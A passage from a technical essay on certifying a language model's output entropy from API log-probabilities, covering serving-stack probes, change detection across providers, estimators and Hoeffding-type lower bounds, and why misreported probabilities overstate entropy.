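A provider may have good reasons to return fewer log-probabilities. The last layer of a language model computes its scores, often more than 100,000 of them, from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of that list and recover much of the last layer's weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 that extracted such information from commercial models, and an earlier one that reconstructed hidden prompts from log-probabilities. Returning many values is also slow. According to the answer on vLLM's forum, the running time is nearly proportional to the number of log-probabilities per token.

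A limit on the number of alternatives does not affect the verifier if the stack always includes the token it sampled, as vLLM does. Other stacks may omit that token. In OpenAI's programming library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob* defines the log-probability for tokens among the 20 most likely. A token outside the top 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, so the verifier can safely count 4.4 bits for it, or more if the twentieth token's probability is below 1/21. If the stack returns a placeholder for the missing value, such as a huge negative number, the verifier has to replace it before averaging, because a single placeholder could add thousands of bits.

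Rounding does little harm. If the stack rounds each natural logarithm to two decimal places, the error is at most 0.005 per token, or 0.72 bits over an output of 100 tokens. A verifier that needs 40 bits can require an average of 40.72. A stack that always rounds towards more negative numbers could overstate the surprisal by twice as much.

### Simple probes

The verifier can find out a good deal without access to the operator's settings. One probe sends the same prompt at two temperatures and compares the log-probabilities listed for the first output token, where the context is identical. Raw values stay the same apart from small fluctuations. Processed values change in a predictable way, because the formula for the softmax gives

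log P(i, T) − log P(j, T) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T

Halving the temperature should therefore double the gap between any two tokens' log-probabilities. In the four-token example, A is twice as likely as B at a temperature of 1 and four times as likely at 0.5. If the gap grows by some other factor, something in the stack has changed the requested temperature.

If the reported log-probabilities don't change with temperature, they may have been computed before temperature was applied, or a gateway may have ignored the temperature setting. The verifier can tell these apart by sending the same request many times at a temperature near zero. If the first token still varies as much as before, the setting never reached the sampler. Serving stacks do sometimes ignore parameters without reporting an error. In one user's test in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 accepted a request that specified a number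 of alternatives but returned no log-probabilities, because the request lacked a second option.

A similar probe for truncation sets top-k to 2. Processed values then show only two tokens, with probabilities that sum to one, while raw values still list all the alternatives. Whatever the settings, if the listed probabilities add up to clearly more than one, or any log-probability is positive, the stack is returning something other than log-probabilities, perhaps logits.

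The verifier can also send a finished output back as part of the prompt and ask for the log-probabilities of its tokens, which both vLLM and SGLang can return. The stack doesn't sample prompt tokens, so their log-probabilities would normally be raw. If they match the ones returned during generation at a temperature of 0.6, those were raw too. The prompt has to contain the same tokens in the same positions, including any hidden markers that the stack adds around a conversation, so it is safer to send token IDs than text.

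These probes can identify an honest stack's settings, but they can't prove that a stack drew its tokens from the distribution it reports, because both sets of numbers come from the same source. A stack that picks its answers from a stored list could still run the real model on each answer and return consistent scores.

### One text, several token sequences

The returned log-probabilities are for token sequences, but users and accomplices read text, and several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, a vocabulary may allow "unlock" to be written as one token or as "un" followed by "lock". If the model produces each version with probability 1/4, each has a surprisal of 2 bits, but the text "unlock" has probability 1/2 and a surprisal of only 1 bit.

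Text is a feature of the token sequence, so the rule for features applies:

H(text) = H(tokens) − H(tokens | text)

The last term is the entropy in how the model splits the text into tokens. Forty words with two equally likely splits each would give 40 bits of token entropy even if the text never changed.

For an ordinary model the difference should be small, because the model is trained on text that its tokeniser splits in one standard way. The verifier can check this by retokenising each output's text and comparing the result with the tokens the stack returned. If all 400 outputs match, non-standard sequences very likely make up less than 1 percent of the total. They could still matter if each had a very high surprisal, so a cautious verifier would ask the provider to reject non-standard splits.

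The exact probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it into tokens, but the number of splits can grow exponentially with the text's length. Summing over only some of them underestimates the probability, so it still overstates the text's surprisal.

### Why identical requests give different numbers

The returned log-probabilities vary even when the settings are fixed. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probability of each possible first token fluctuated around an average. Temperature can't explain this, because they worked with log-probabilities at a temperature of 1.

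The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor does many such additions for each token, and it may group them differently depending on how many requests it handles at once.

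Chauvin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that traces variation on a single processor to these changes in batch size. The software usually gives the same result for the same batch, but a user can't control which other requests are in it. Successive requests may also go to different types of hardware. With SGLang, the result can also depend on whether the software has stored its calculations for the start of the prompt from an earlier request.

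Low precision makes the differences larger. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a score in that range moves by one step, the token's log-probability can change by up to 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits. SGLang has options to compute the final scores in a 32-bit format and to make results independent of the batch, so an operator who wants to help a verifier can remove much of the variation.

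The fluctuation is not an error for the certificate if the stack samples each token from the same scores that it reports, because every surprisal is then correct for the calculation that produced it, just as it was when the context varied between requests. The fluctuation matters more when a finished output is scored again, because the second calculation uses different scores. Independent errors of 0.05 bits per token would add up to about 0.5 bits over 100 tokens, and averaging over 400 outputs would reduce this to 0.025 bits. A constant difference of 0.05 bits per token would add up to 5 bits and would not average out. The verifier should therefore compare averages over many outputs and treat a consistent difference as a sign that the two sets of numbers describe different distributions.

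### Detecting changes over time

A certificate also goes out of date if the provider changes the model. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap test for such changes that allows for the fluctuation. It sends "x" several times in each of two periods, asks for one output token, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. If a candidate is missing from one response, the test gives it the lowest value in that response. It then averages each candidate's values within each period and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

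S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here *n* is the number of different candidates seen. To decide whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the test pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recomputes *S* for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits whose *S* is at least as large as the observed value.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the test can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, adding noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the test prompts with other traffic to create realistic fluctuations. Each test used ten responses from the original and ten from the altered version.

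Each method's score was how often it gave an altered model a larger statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The log-probability test scored 0.915, asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and a method that compares sampled texts scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the log-probability test's clearer advantage over the algebra questions is cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly testing for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the sampled texts.

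The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning and the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. For one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues then tested 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared neighbouring windows of 24 responses and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the candidates' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule misses the subtle changes that the test detected in the laboratory. It still flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. Fireworks had nine suspected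 changes across 14 endpoints, and OpenAI had none across 19.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably harmless. The token names changed at a Chutes endpoint while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokeniser.

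The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, which gives an endpoint about a 7 percent chance of a large change within a month of certification. A verifier could run the test just before and just after collecting its 400 outputs, and then regularly for as long as it relies on the certificate. A provider that recognised the test prompt could evade the test. The test would also miss some honest changes. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by raising the probability of the end token, which may not affect the first token. If the stack returns raw log-probabilities, the test also can't detect a change in temperature or truncation. For example, if a gateway started replacing a requested temperature of 1 with 0.5, the averages for "x" would stay the same.

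## Estimating entropy when the reported probabilities are correct

Suppose the verifier has established that the reported probabilities are the ones the stack samples from, so *q* equals *p*. It has 400 outputs for one prompt, each with its token log-probabilities. The average surprisal of these outputs will differ somewhat from the entropy, which is the average over all outputs the model could produce. The verifier needs to know how large that difference could be before it can certify 40 bits of entropy.

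### Averaging the surprisals

For M sampled outputs, the estimate is the mean of their surprisals:

Ĥ = (1/M) · Σᵢ log₂(1/p(yᵢ))

An output *y* occurs with probability p(y) and contributes its surprisal, log₂(1/p(y)), to the average. The expected value of each term is therefore Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y)), which is the Shannon entropy. Averaging over more outputs leaves the expected value unchanged and reduces the noise. The typical error with M outputs is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the surprisal. With 400 outputs that is σ/20, or half a bit if σ is 10 bits. If all outputs are equally likely, σ is zero and a single output gives the entropy exactly.

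Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They sampled answers to multiple-choice questions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their entropy estimate kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. They conclude that small samples systematically underestimate entropy by missing the long tail of rare outputs.

An average of correct surprisals has no such bias, since its expected value equals the entropy at every sample size. But it can still be too low more often than too high. Suppose one output in a thousand belongs to a branch where surprisals are around 4,000 bits. The branch adds 4 bits to the entropy, but 400 samples miss it two times in three, and the estimate is then about 4 bits short. In the remaining cases, the estimate is too high by enough to offset the shortfall on average. A verifier that needs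 a guarantee has to account for these overestimates, because they could let a model pass that should fail.

### Averaging the next-token entropies

Part of the noise in a surprisal comes from the luck of each draw. If the next word is "the" with probability 0.9 and "a" with probability 0.1, the draw adds either 0.15 or 3.32 bits to the output's surprisal. The entropy of that choice is 0.47 bits in both cases. If the stack returns the whole next-token distribution, the verifier can remove this luck by adding up the entropies of the distributions along the output:

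h(y) = Σₜ H(Yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sampled tokens now matter only because they determine the context for later positions. *h* also averages to the entropy because, given the text so far, the difference between a token's surprisal and the entropy of the distribution it came from is zero on average. The sum of these differences over an output is therefore also zero on average. Yang and colleagues also prove that the differences at separate positions are uncorrelated.

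Statisticians call this kind of replacement Rao-Blackwellization. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell apply it to KL divergence in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025). KL divergence is never negative, but plain averaging is so noisy that it can give a negative estimate. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured the new model's divergence from the original. Their estimator varied much less from run to run than the plain average.

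*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the entropy version to look a few tokens ahead and reports very low variance from only two to four sampled continuations. Whole outputs can diverge more than these short continuations, so four samples may not be enough to certify their entropy.

For entropy, the estimator from Amini and colleagues can have a higher variance than the plain average, although they state that it never does. The replacement reduces the variance at each position taken separately, but the sum over positions can still vary more. Suppose a model has four equally likely outputs, one starting with token A and three starting with token B. Every output has a surprisal of 2 bits, so the plain average has zero variance. The first token's distribution has an entropy of 0.81 bits. After A nothing remains to choose, and after B the choice among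 three outputs has an entropy of 1.58 bits. The sum is therefore 0.81 bits a quarter of the time and 2.40 bits otherwise, with an average of 2 bits.

The opposite extreme is an output of fixed length in which every next-token distribution has the same entropy. The sum of these entropies is then the same for every output, so one sample is enough, however much the surprisals vary. Real outputs are probably closer to this case, but the verifier should still choose its estimator before seeing the data, because picking the higher estimate afterward would bias the result.

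The method also needs far more data. For 400 outputs of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the stack would have to return 4 billion probabilities, compared with 40,000 for the plain average. Yang and colleagues compute exact entropies for short outputs and use surprisals for long ones, with a threshold between 20 and 50 tokens.

### When the stack lists only the most likely tokens

Most stacks return at most the *k* most likely tokens at each position. Let their probabilities be p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_k, and let *r* be the leftover probability that the listed tokens do not account for. The verifier can't compute the exact entropy of this distribution, but it can find a lower limit. An unlisted token cannot have a probability above p_k, or it would be on the list. Its probability also cannot exceed *r*, because all unlisted tokens share *r* between them. Each unlisted token therefore has a surprisal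 of at least log₂(1/min(r, p_k)), and together they have a weight of *r*:

H(Yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂(1/pᵢ) + r · log₂(1/min(r, p_k))

Suppose a stack lists five tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. These contribute 1.76 bits to the entropy. The remaining probability is 0.2, and no unlisted token can have a probability above 0.05, so the unlisted tokens contribute at least 0.2 × 4.32 = 0.86 bits. The lower limit on the entropy is therefore 2.62 bits. The true entropy would equal this limit if exactly four other tokens were possible, each with a probability of 0.05. If the remaining probability were instead spread evenly over the rest of a 100,000-token vocabulary, it would contribute 3.79 bits and the total would be 5.54 bits.

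The sum of these lower limits over an output is never larger than h(y), so its average is never larger than the entropy. Each limit can be computed whether or not the sampled token is on the list, whereas with plain surprisals the verifier has to substitute a safe minimum whenever the stack leaves out that token's probability.

The loss from truncation depends on *r*. If the listed tokens cover 99.9 percent of the probability at each position, the leftover contributes between 0.01 and 0.027 bits per position in a 100,000-token vocabulary. A verifier that counts only the minimum therefore loses less than 2 bits over 100 tokens. An output with many open choices would lose more, though it would usually also have more entropy to spare.

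### An algorithm that works for any distribution

*Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, by Canonne and Rubinfeld, shows how many samples are enough to estimate entropy when the verifier knows nothing about the distribution beforehand except the number of possible outputs, *n*. The verifier can draw samples and look up the probability of any output.

They also start from the average surprisal. The obstacle is that surprisal has no upper limit, so a single extremely rare outcome could dominate the average. Their algorithm counts an outcome's surprisal as zero if its probability is below a cutoff

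τ = (Δ/n) / (10 · log₂(n/Δ))

where Δ is the error the user will accept, in bits. This lowers the estimate, but only slightly. The contribution of an outcome with probability *x* to the entropy is x · log₂(1/x), which shrinks to zero as *x* does. Each discarded outcome therefore contributes less than τ · log₂(1/τ), and since there are at most *n* of them, the total loss is at most Δ/2.

Every value that enters the average now lies between 0 and log₂(1/τ), which is roughly log₂(n/Δ). A Chernoff bound limits how often an average of independent bounded values strays far from its expected value. Here, the probability of straying by more than Δ/2 falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. A sample count of order

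log²(n/Δ) / Δ²

keeps the total error within Δ with a probability of at least two thirds. Repeating the procedure and taking the median result raises the confidence at little extra cost.

The number of samples the algorithm needs depends on the number of possible outputs, *n*, only through its logarithm, but it is still large for text. For an error of 1 bit, the algorithm needs several thousand samples when *n* is 2⁴⁰. It needs several million when the possible outputs are all strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, where log₂ *n* is 1,661.

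Canonne and Rubinfeld's algorithm also tolerates an error of up to a factor of 1 + γ in each probability, where γ is the smaller of 2^(Δ/3) − 1 and 1. If the entropy estimate may be off by Δ = 1 bit, each probability may be off by about 26 percent. A factor of 1 + γ shifts a surprisal by at most log₂(1 + γ) bits, so the average surprisal also shifts by at most that much. For a language model, the factor applies to the probability of a whole output. An error of 1 percent per token, always in the same direction, shifts the surprisal of a 100-token output by 1.4 bits.

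As Canonne and Rubinfeld recount, Batu and colleagues had already averaged surprisals to estimate entropy to within a percentage of its true value. Their sample count grows as log² *n* / *h*², where *h* is a known lower limit on the entropy. Guha and colleagues added a cutoff and reduced this to log *n* / *h*, which matches a lower bound that Batu and colleagues had proved. Neither method suits a verifier that is trying to establish that the entropy is at least 40 bits, because both assume that such a limit is already known. The algorithm in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* does not need a known lower limit.

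### Why rare outputs make the general problem hard

Canonne and Rubinfeld use two families of distributions to show that no method can avoid the dependence on log *n*. In both families, one outcome has probability 1 − 1/log *n*, and a random set of other outcomes shares the remaining probability equally. The set has log *n* members in one family and n^(1/4) times as many in the other.

With 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes, the dominant one has a probability of 97.5 percent, and the remaining 2.5 percent is divided among either 40 outcomes or 40,960. The entropies of these two distributions differ by a quarter of a bit. An algorithm that draws ten samples has about a 78 percent chance of seeing only the dominant outcome. Asking for the probabilities of other outcomes doesn't help, because almost all of the trillion possible guesses have probability zero. For *n* possible outcomes, the algorithm needs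 on the order of log *n* samples before it is likely to see a rare one.

*The Query Complexity of Estimating Entropy* (Jafarov, 2016) raises this lower bound to log² *n* / Δ², which matches the algorithm. The construction divides the outcomes into blocks with equal total probability. For each block, a coin toss determines whether the probability is spread evenly over the block's members or placed entirely on one of them. Spread-out blocks contribute more entropy, so anyone who can estimate the total entropy can also estimate how often the coin came up heads.

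Detecting a small bias λ in a coin takes about 1/λ² tosses, and each sample or probability query reveals the result of at most one toss. The bias that corresponds to an entropy difference of Δ is proportional to Δ/log *n*, which gives the bound. The proof uses very unequal constants, and for an error of 1 bit it applies only if log *n* is at least 16 million. It therefore shows how the sample count must grow, but not that 400 outputs of ordinary length are too few.

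The same thesis shows that probabilities help much less with other kinds of entropy. Rényi entropy is a family of measures with a parameter α, and it approaches min-entropy as α grows:

H_α(p) = (1/(1 − α)) · log₂ Σ p(y)^α

For any α above 1, Jafarov proves that the number of queries needed grows as n^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2 and n = 2⁴⁰ possible outputs, this is about a million, up to a constant factor. As α increases, the exponent approaches 1, and the algorithm may have to query a large share of all possible outputs. As with min-entropy, a single likely output missing from the sample can determine the entropy. Reported probabilities therefore make it possible to certify Shannon entropy with few queries, but not min-entropy.

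Golia, Juba and Meel (2022), in *A Scalable Shannon Entropy Estimator*, overcome the problem of the dominant outcome with a stronger kind of access. Their algorithm can sample from any chosen set of outcomes and receives each sample's probability under the original distribution. They wanted to measure how much secret information a program leaks. A password checker, for example, almost always answers "incorrect password", so the entropy of its answer is tiny and an ordinary sample would contain only rejections.

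Their algorithm draws a few samples and checks whether any outcome has a probability *r* above one half. If so, it sets that outcome aside and samples only from the others. The entropy is then

H = r · log₂(1/r) + (1 − r) · (average surprisal of the other outcomes)

The algorithm splits its samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so that a few extreme values don't ruin the result. With 2^m possible outcomes, it needs on the order of m/ε² samples to reach a relative error of ε, however small the entropy is.

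A verifier could do something similar with forced prefixes. It would choose a position in the dominant answer, force the text up to that point followed by a different token, and let the model continue. If it chooses the position and the token according to the reported probabilities, the results follow the model's distribution over all outputs other than the dominant answer.

But this may not be worth the effort for a certificate. Suppose a model gives one fixed answer 99 percent of the time and otherwise writes something with 4,000 bits of entropy. Its Shannon entropy is about 40 bits, which the method of Golia and colleagues would measure accurately, while an ordinary average over 400 outputs would have a standard error of 20 bits. But the 40-bit requirement was hardly meant to allow a model that nearly always gives the same answer, so the verifier could reasonably reject it.

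### A lower limit from capped surprisals

The verifier has an easier task than these algorithms do, because it only needs to show that the entropy is at least 40 bits. If the true value is 45 or 450, the answer is the same. It can therefore choose a cap *B* and count any surprisal above *B* as exactly *B*. Capping can only reduce a surprisal, so the expected value of the capped surprisal S is at most the entropy:

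H(p) = E[S] ≥ E[min(S, B)]

The capped values lie between 0 and *B*, so an average of independent samples can't stray far above its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of the Chernoff type, gives the size of the margin. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

H(p) ≥ capped mean − B · √(ln(1/δ) / (2M))

In the running example, the verifier has 400 outputs, a cap of 60 bits and a capped mean of 45 bits. It wants 95 percent confidence, so δ is 0.05. The square root is √(2.996/800) = 0.0612, and multiplying by 60 gives 3.7 bits. The verifier can certify 45 − 3.7 = 41.3 bits, which meets the 40-bit requirement.

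The calculation needs 400 independent samples and correct probabilities. It does not use the number of possible outputs, the length of the text or any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The algorithm in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* needs millions of samples for the same text because it must also avoid underestimating the entropy, and its cutoff has to be low enough to keep nearly every output that matters.

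Capping is also better here than setting the surprisal of rare outputs to zero. If every output had a surprisal of 61 bits, zeroing everything above 60 would give an estimate of zero, while capping would give 60. For the model that repeats one answer 99 percent of the time, the capped mean has an expected value of 0.6 bits instead of 40, because each of its rare 4,000-bit outputs counts as 60 bits.

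The number of outputs the verifier needs depends on how far the capped mean lies above the requirement. For a cap of 60 bits and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

| Capped mean | Margin above 40 bits | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 41 bits | 1 bit | 5,393 |
| 42 bits | 2 bits | 1,349 |
| 45 bits | 5 bits | 216 |
| 50 bits | 10 bits | 54 |
| 60 bits | 20 bits | 14 |

The last row applies when every output reaches the cap, which is common when outputs are long. A verifier that can request longer outputs may therefore need far fewer samples, provided the extra text contains choices that matter for the verification.

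A higher cap keeps more of the large surprisals but widens the margin. With 400 outputs, the margin is 3.1 bits for a cap of 50, 6.1 for a cap of 100 and 12.2 for a cap of 200. With a cap below 42.6 bits, the verifier can't certify 40 bits even if every output reaches the cap. The verifier has to choose the cap before looking at the outputs it certifies with, but it can look at a separate batch to choose. Using 100 of the 400 outputs for this and certifying with the other 300 would widen the margin at a cap of 60 from 3.7 to 4.2 bits. Alternatively, the verifier could try five caps on all 400 outputs and require 99 percent confidence for each, which would make the margin at a cap of 60 4.6 bits.

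The 95 percent confidence level also applies to a single test. If a model's true entropy is below 40 bits, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. A provider that can retest after every failure might eventually pass, so the verifier should limit the number of attempts or raise the confidence level with each one.

The lower limit remains valid if the verifier replaces each surprisal with any smaller number. The verifier can therefore use the safe minimum for tokens missing from a top-20 list. It can also subtract the 0.72-bit rounding allowance for 100 tokens, which would still leave 40.6 bits in the running example. The verifier can instead use the sums of next-token entropies, because they have the same expected value as the surprisals, or the lower limits from truncated lists.

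The margin from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the variance of the values, so the less noisy estimator would not reduce it from 3.7 bits. An empirical Bernstein bound would reduce it, because that bound also uses the observed variance. The margin falls to about 2.0 bits if the 400 capped values have a standard deviation of 5 bits, and to about 2.7 bits if the standard deviation is 10 bits. The verifier has to choose the bound beforehand, as it does the cap.

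### How much surprisal varies between outputs

The sample size therefore depends on how much entropy the model produces per token and how much the total entropy varies from one output to the next. Yang and colleagues measured the entropy per token and expressed it as a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy. A branching factor of 2 means 1 bit per token, and 1.2 means 0.26 bits.

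They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with aligned models, which are trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Most tests used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, with 50 outputs per prompt. Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of the output, it could reduce it by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2 (3.6 to 0.26 bits per token).

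A 50-token answer with a branching factor of 1.2 carries about 13 bits, so it could not meet a 40-bit requirement no matter how many samples the verifier took. Reaching 40 bits would take about 150 such tokens. The branching factor varies with the task and the model. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, it was 1.23 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, and 1.31 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so 40 bits would take about 134 and 103 tokens respectively. In a story-writing task, one family of models started at 4.05 and fell to 2.17 after preference training, and at 2.17 it would take about 36 tokens to reach 40 bits.

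These figures are averages, and the branching factor often falls as an output gets longer. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. An answer twice as long may therefore have less than twice the entropy. These models are also all older than the current ones. Geng and colleagues found that token entropy tends to fall as capability rises, which suggests that newer models may need even longer answers to reach the same entropy.

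Yang and colleagues also measured the variation between outputs, but for the surprisal per token. Its standard deviation fell quickly with length and reached practical levels within about 20 tokens. The total surprisal can still vary widely. If the deviations at different positions are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the length, while that of the average shrinks by the same factor. A standard deviation of 0.05 bits per token means a standard deviation of 10 bits in the total for a 200-token answer.

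As a simple model, suppose each position has one likely token, with probability 0.955, and one unlikely alternative. The branching factor is then about 1.2, and 171 tokens carry 45 bits. About three quarters of this surprisal comes from the seven or eight positions where the unlikely token appears. The number of these positions varies by chance, which gives the total surprisal a standard deviation of about 12 bits, so the average over 400 outputs would have a standard error of 0.6 bits. Capping each output's surprisal at 60 bits would lower the mean by about 0.7 bits, and the verifier could still expect to certify 40 bits with Hoeffding's inequality.

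However, about 36 percent of the outputs would have a surprisal below 40 bits, so the model would pass a requirement on Shannon entropy but fail the additional check that no sampled output has a surprisal below 40 bits. With 300 tokens per answer, the share below 40 bits would drop to about 0.25 percent. An aligned model may therefore need answers about twice as long to pass both tests.

Differences in length cause further variation. Suppose half the answers have 100 of these tokens and half have 240. The entropy is still about 45 bits, but the short answers average 26 bits and many long ones exceed the cap of 60. The capped mean would be about 41 bits, and with 400 outputs the verifier could certify only 37. Summing next-token entropies would not remove this variation, because short answers have fewer distributions to sum. With 1,000 outputs and a cap of 80 bits, the verifier could expect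 to certify about 41 bits.

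## Why wrong probabilities overstate the entropy

The 41.3 bits the verifier certified from 400 outputs depend on *q* being equal to *p*. If a stack reports values from before the temperature adjustment, or its report is wrong in some other way, the same calculation still produces a number, but one that is too high on average.

### The cross-entropy identity

The verifier scores outputs drawn from *p* with the probabilities in *q*. The reported surprisal of an output is its true surprisal plus an error term:

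log₂(1/q(y)) = log₂(1/p(y)) + log₂(p(y)/q(y))

Averaging both sides over outputs drawn from *p* gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The left side is the cross-entropy, the expected value of the verifier's average. KL(p‖q) is the average error, which *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* describes as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from *p* with a code designed for *q*.

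For a single output, the error can be negative, because *q* may give that output more probability than *p* does. But the average error can't be negative if the reported probabilities of all outputs sum to at most one. The proof uses the fact that ln x is never larger than x − 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over *p* gives

Σ p(y) · ln(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0

The left side is minus the KL divergence in nats, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if *q* matches *p* on every output. The verifier needs a lower limit on entropy, so overestimating it is unsafe.

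If the reported probabilities sum to less than one, the overstatement grows; a sum of one half adds one bit. If they sum to a number *S* greater than one, the average can fall below the true entropy, but by at most log₂ S bits.

Taking more samples doesn't remove the error. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that the average of N reported surprisals approaches the cross-entropy H(p, q) at a rate of 1/√N if the surprisals are bounded. With a million outputs, the verifier would know H(p, q) very precisely but still not know how much of it is KL divergence.

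McAllester and Stratos use the same identity to get an upper limit on entropy. They fit language models to text and treat each model's cross-entropy as an estimate of the text's entropy, since a better model can only lower the estimate towards the true value. They then subtract one estimate from another to measure how much information two texts share. The result was about 120 bits for related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly paired ones, although shared information can't be negative. Apart from sampling error, a negative result means that the two models overstated the entropies by different amounts.

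### Sampling at one temperature and reporting another

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The stack reports probabilities at a temperature of 1 but samples at 0.5:

| Score | Reported probability (q) | Actual probability (p) | Reported surprisal | True surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.59 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 2.03 bits | 3.09 bits |
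| 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 3.47 bits | 5.98 bits |

The true entropy is the average of the last column weighted by *p*:

0.867 × 0.21 + 0.117 × 3.09 + 0.016 × 5.98 = 0.64 bits

The verifier sees tokens drawn from *p* but averages the reported surprisals:

0.867 × 0.59 + 0.117 × 2.03 + 0.016 × 3.47 = 0.80 bits

The average reported surprisal exceeds the true entropy by the KL divergence, which is 0.17 bits before rounding. The reported probabilities understate the surprisal of the two less likely tokens, but they overstate the surprisal of the most likely token, which appears often enough to raise the average.

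If the verifier instead averages the entropies of the reported next-token distributions, it weights the reported surprisals by *q*:

0.665 × 0.59 + 0.245 × 2.03 + 0.090 × 3.47 = 1.20 bits

An output of 60 tokens with a true entropy of 38.2 bits falls short of the requirement, but its reported token entropies sum to 72 bits, nearly twice the true value. Its average reported surprisal is 48.2 bits. With 400 outputs and a cap of 60 bits, the verifier would subtract a margin of 3.7 bits and certify 44.5 bits, which is still 6.3 bits above the true entropy.

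The gap between 0.80 and 1.20 bits per token suggests that *q* differs from *p*. If they were equal, the two estimates would have the same expected value, and any difference would be sampling noise. Over 400 outputs of 60 tokens, that noise would be about 0.006 bits per token, while the gap is 0.40.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* makes a similar comparison for a different purpose. It calls a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its log loss, or cross-entropy, on human text. A model whose reported probabilities are accurate can still fail that comparison because it imitates people imperfectly. The outputs the verifier checks come from the stack itself, so imperfect imitation can't explain a gap.

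The gap doesn't measure the size of the error, though. In the example, the gap is 0.40 bits and the overstatement is 0.17 bits. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* derives an upper limit on the gap between H(p, q) and H(q), and this limit grows faster than the length of the output, so a nearly accurate *q* could still produce a large gap over a long output.

The gap can also have the opposite sign. If the stack samples at a temperature of 1 and reports probabilities at 0.5, the results are:

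| | Sampled at 0.5, reported at 1 | Sampled at 1, reported at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 0.64 bits | 1.20 bits |
| Average reported surprisal | 0.80 bits | 1.43 bits |
| Average reported entropy | 1.20 bits | 0.64 bits |

The average surprisal is too high whether the reported distribution is wider or narrower than the real one. The average of the reported entropies may be too high or too low. Taking the smaller of the two estimates would be safe when the reported distribution is narrower, but not when it is wider.

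### Two wrong estimates that agree

Suppose *q* is uniform over 2⁴⁰ outputs, but the sampler always returns the same one. For example, each output might have 40 tokens, with the stack reporting two equally likely options at every position. The reported surprisal and the entropy of the reported distribution are then both 1 bit per token. Both estimates are exactly 40 bits for every output, so they agree and don't vary between samples. The true entropy is zero, and the KL divergence is 40 bits.

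The gap disappears because every output has the same reported surprisal, so the average is the same whether the weights come from *p* or *q*. The verifier would notice 400 identical outputs. But if the sampler picked from a stored list of 2²⁰ outputs, as in the earlier example, repeats would be unlikely and both estimates would still be 40 bits.

A non-uniform *q* can also hide the error if the sampler favours outputs whose reported surprisal is close to the sum of the reported entropies along them. A gap between the two is therefore evidence against the reported probabilities, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence for them.

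### Why a small distance between p and q is not enough

A small error in the probabilities can cause a large error in the entropy. The usual measure of error in the probabilities is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to any set of outputs. At a distance of 0.01, these probabilities differ by at most one percentage point.

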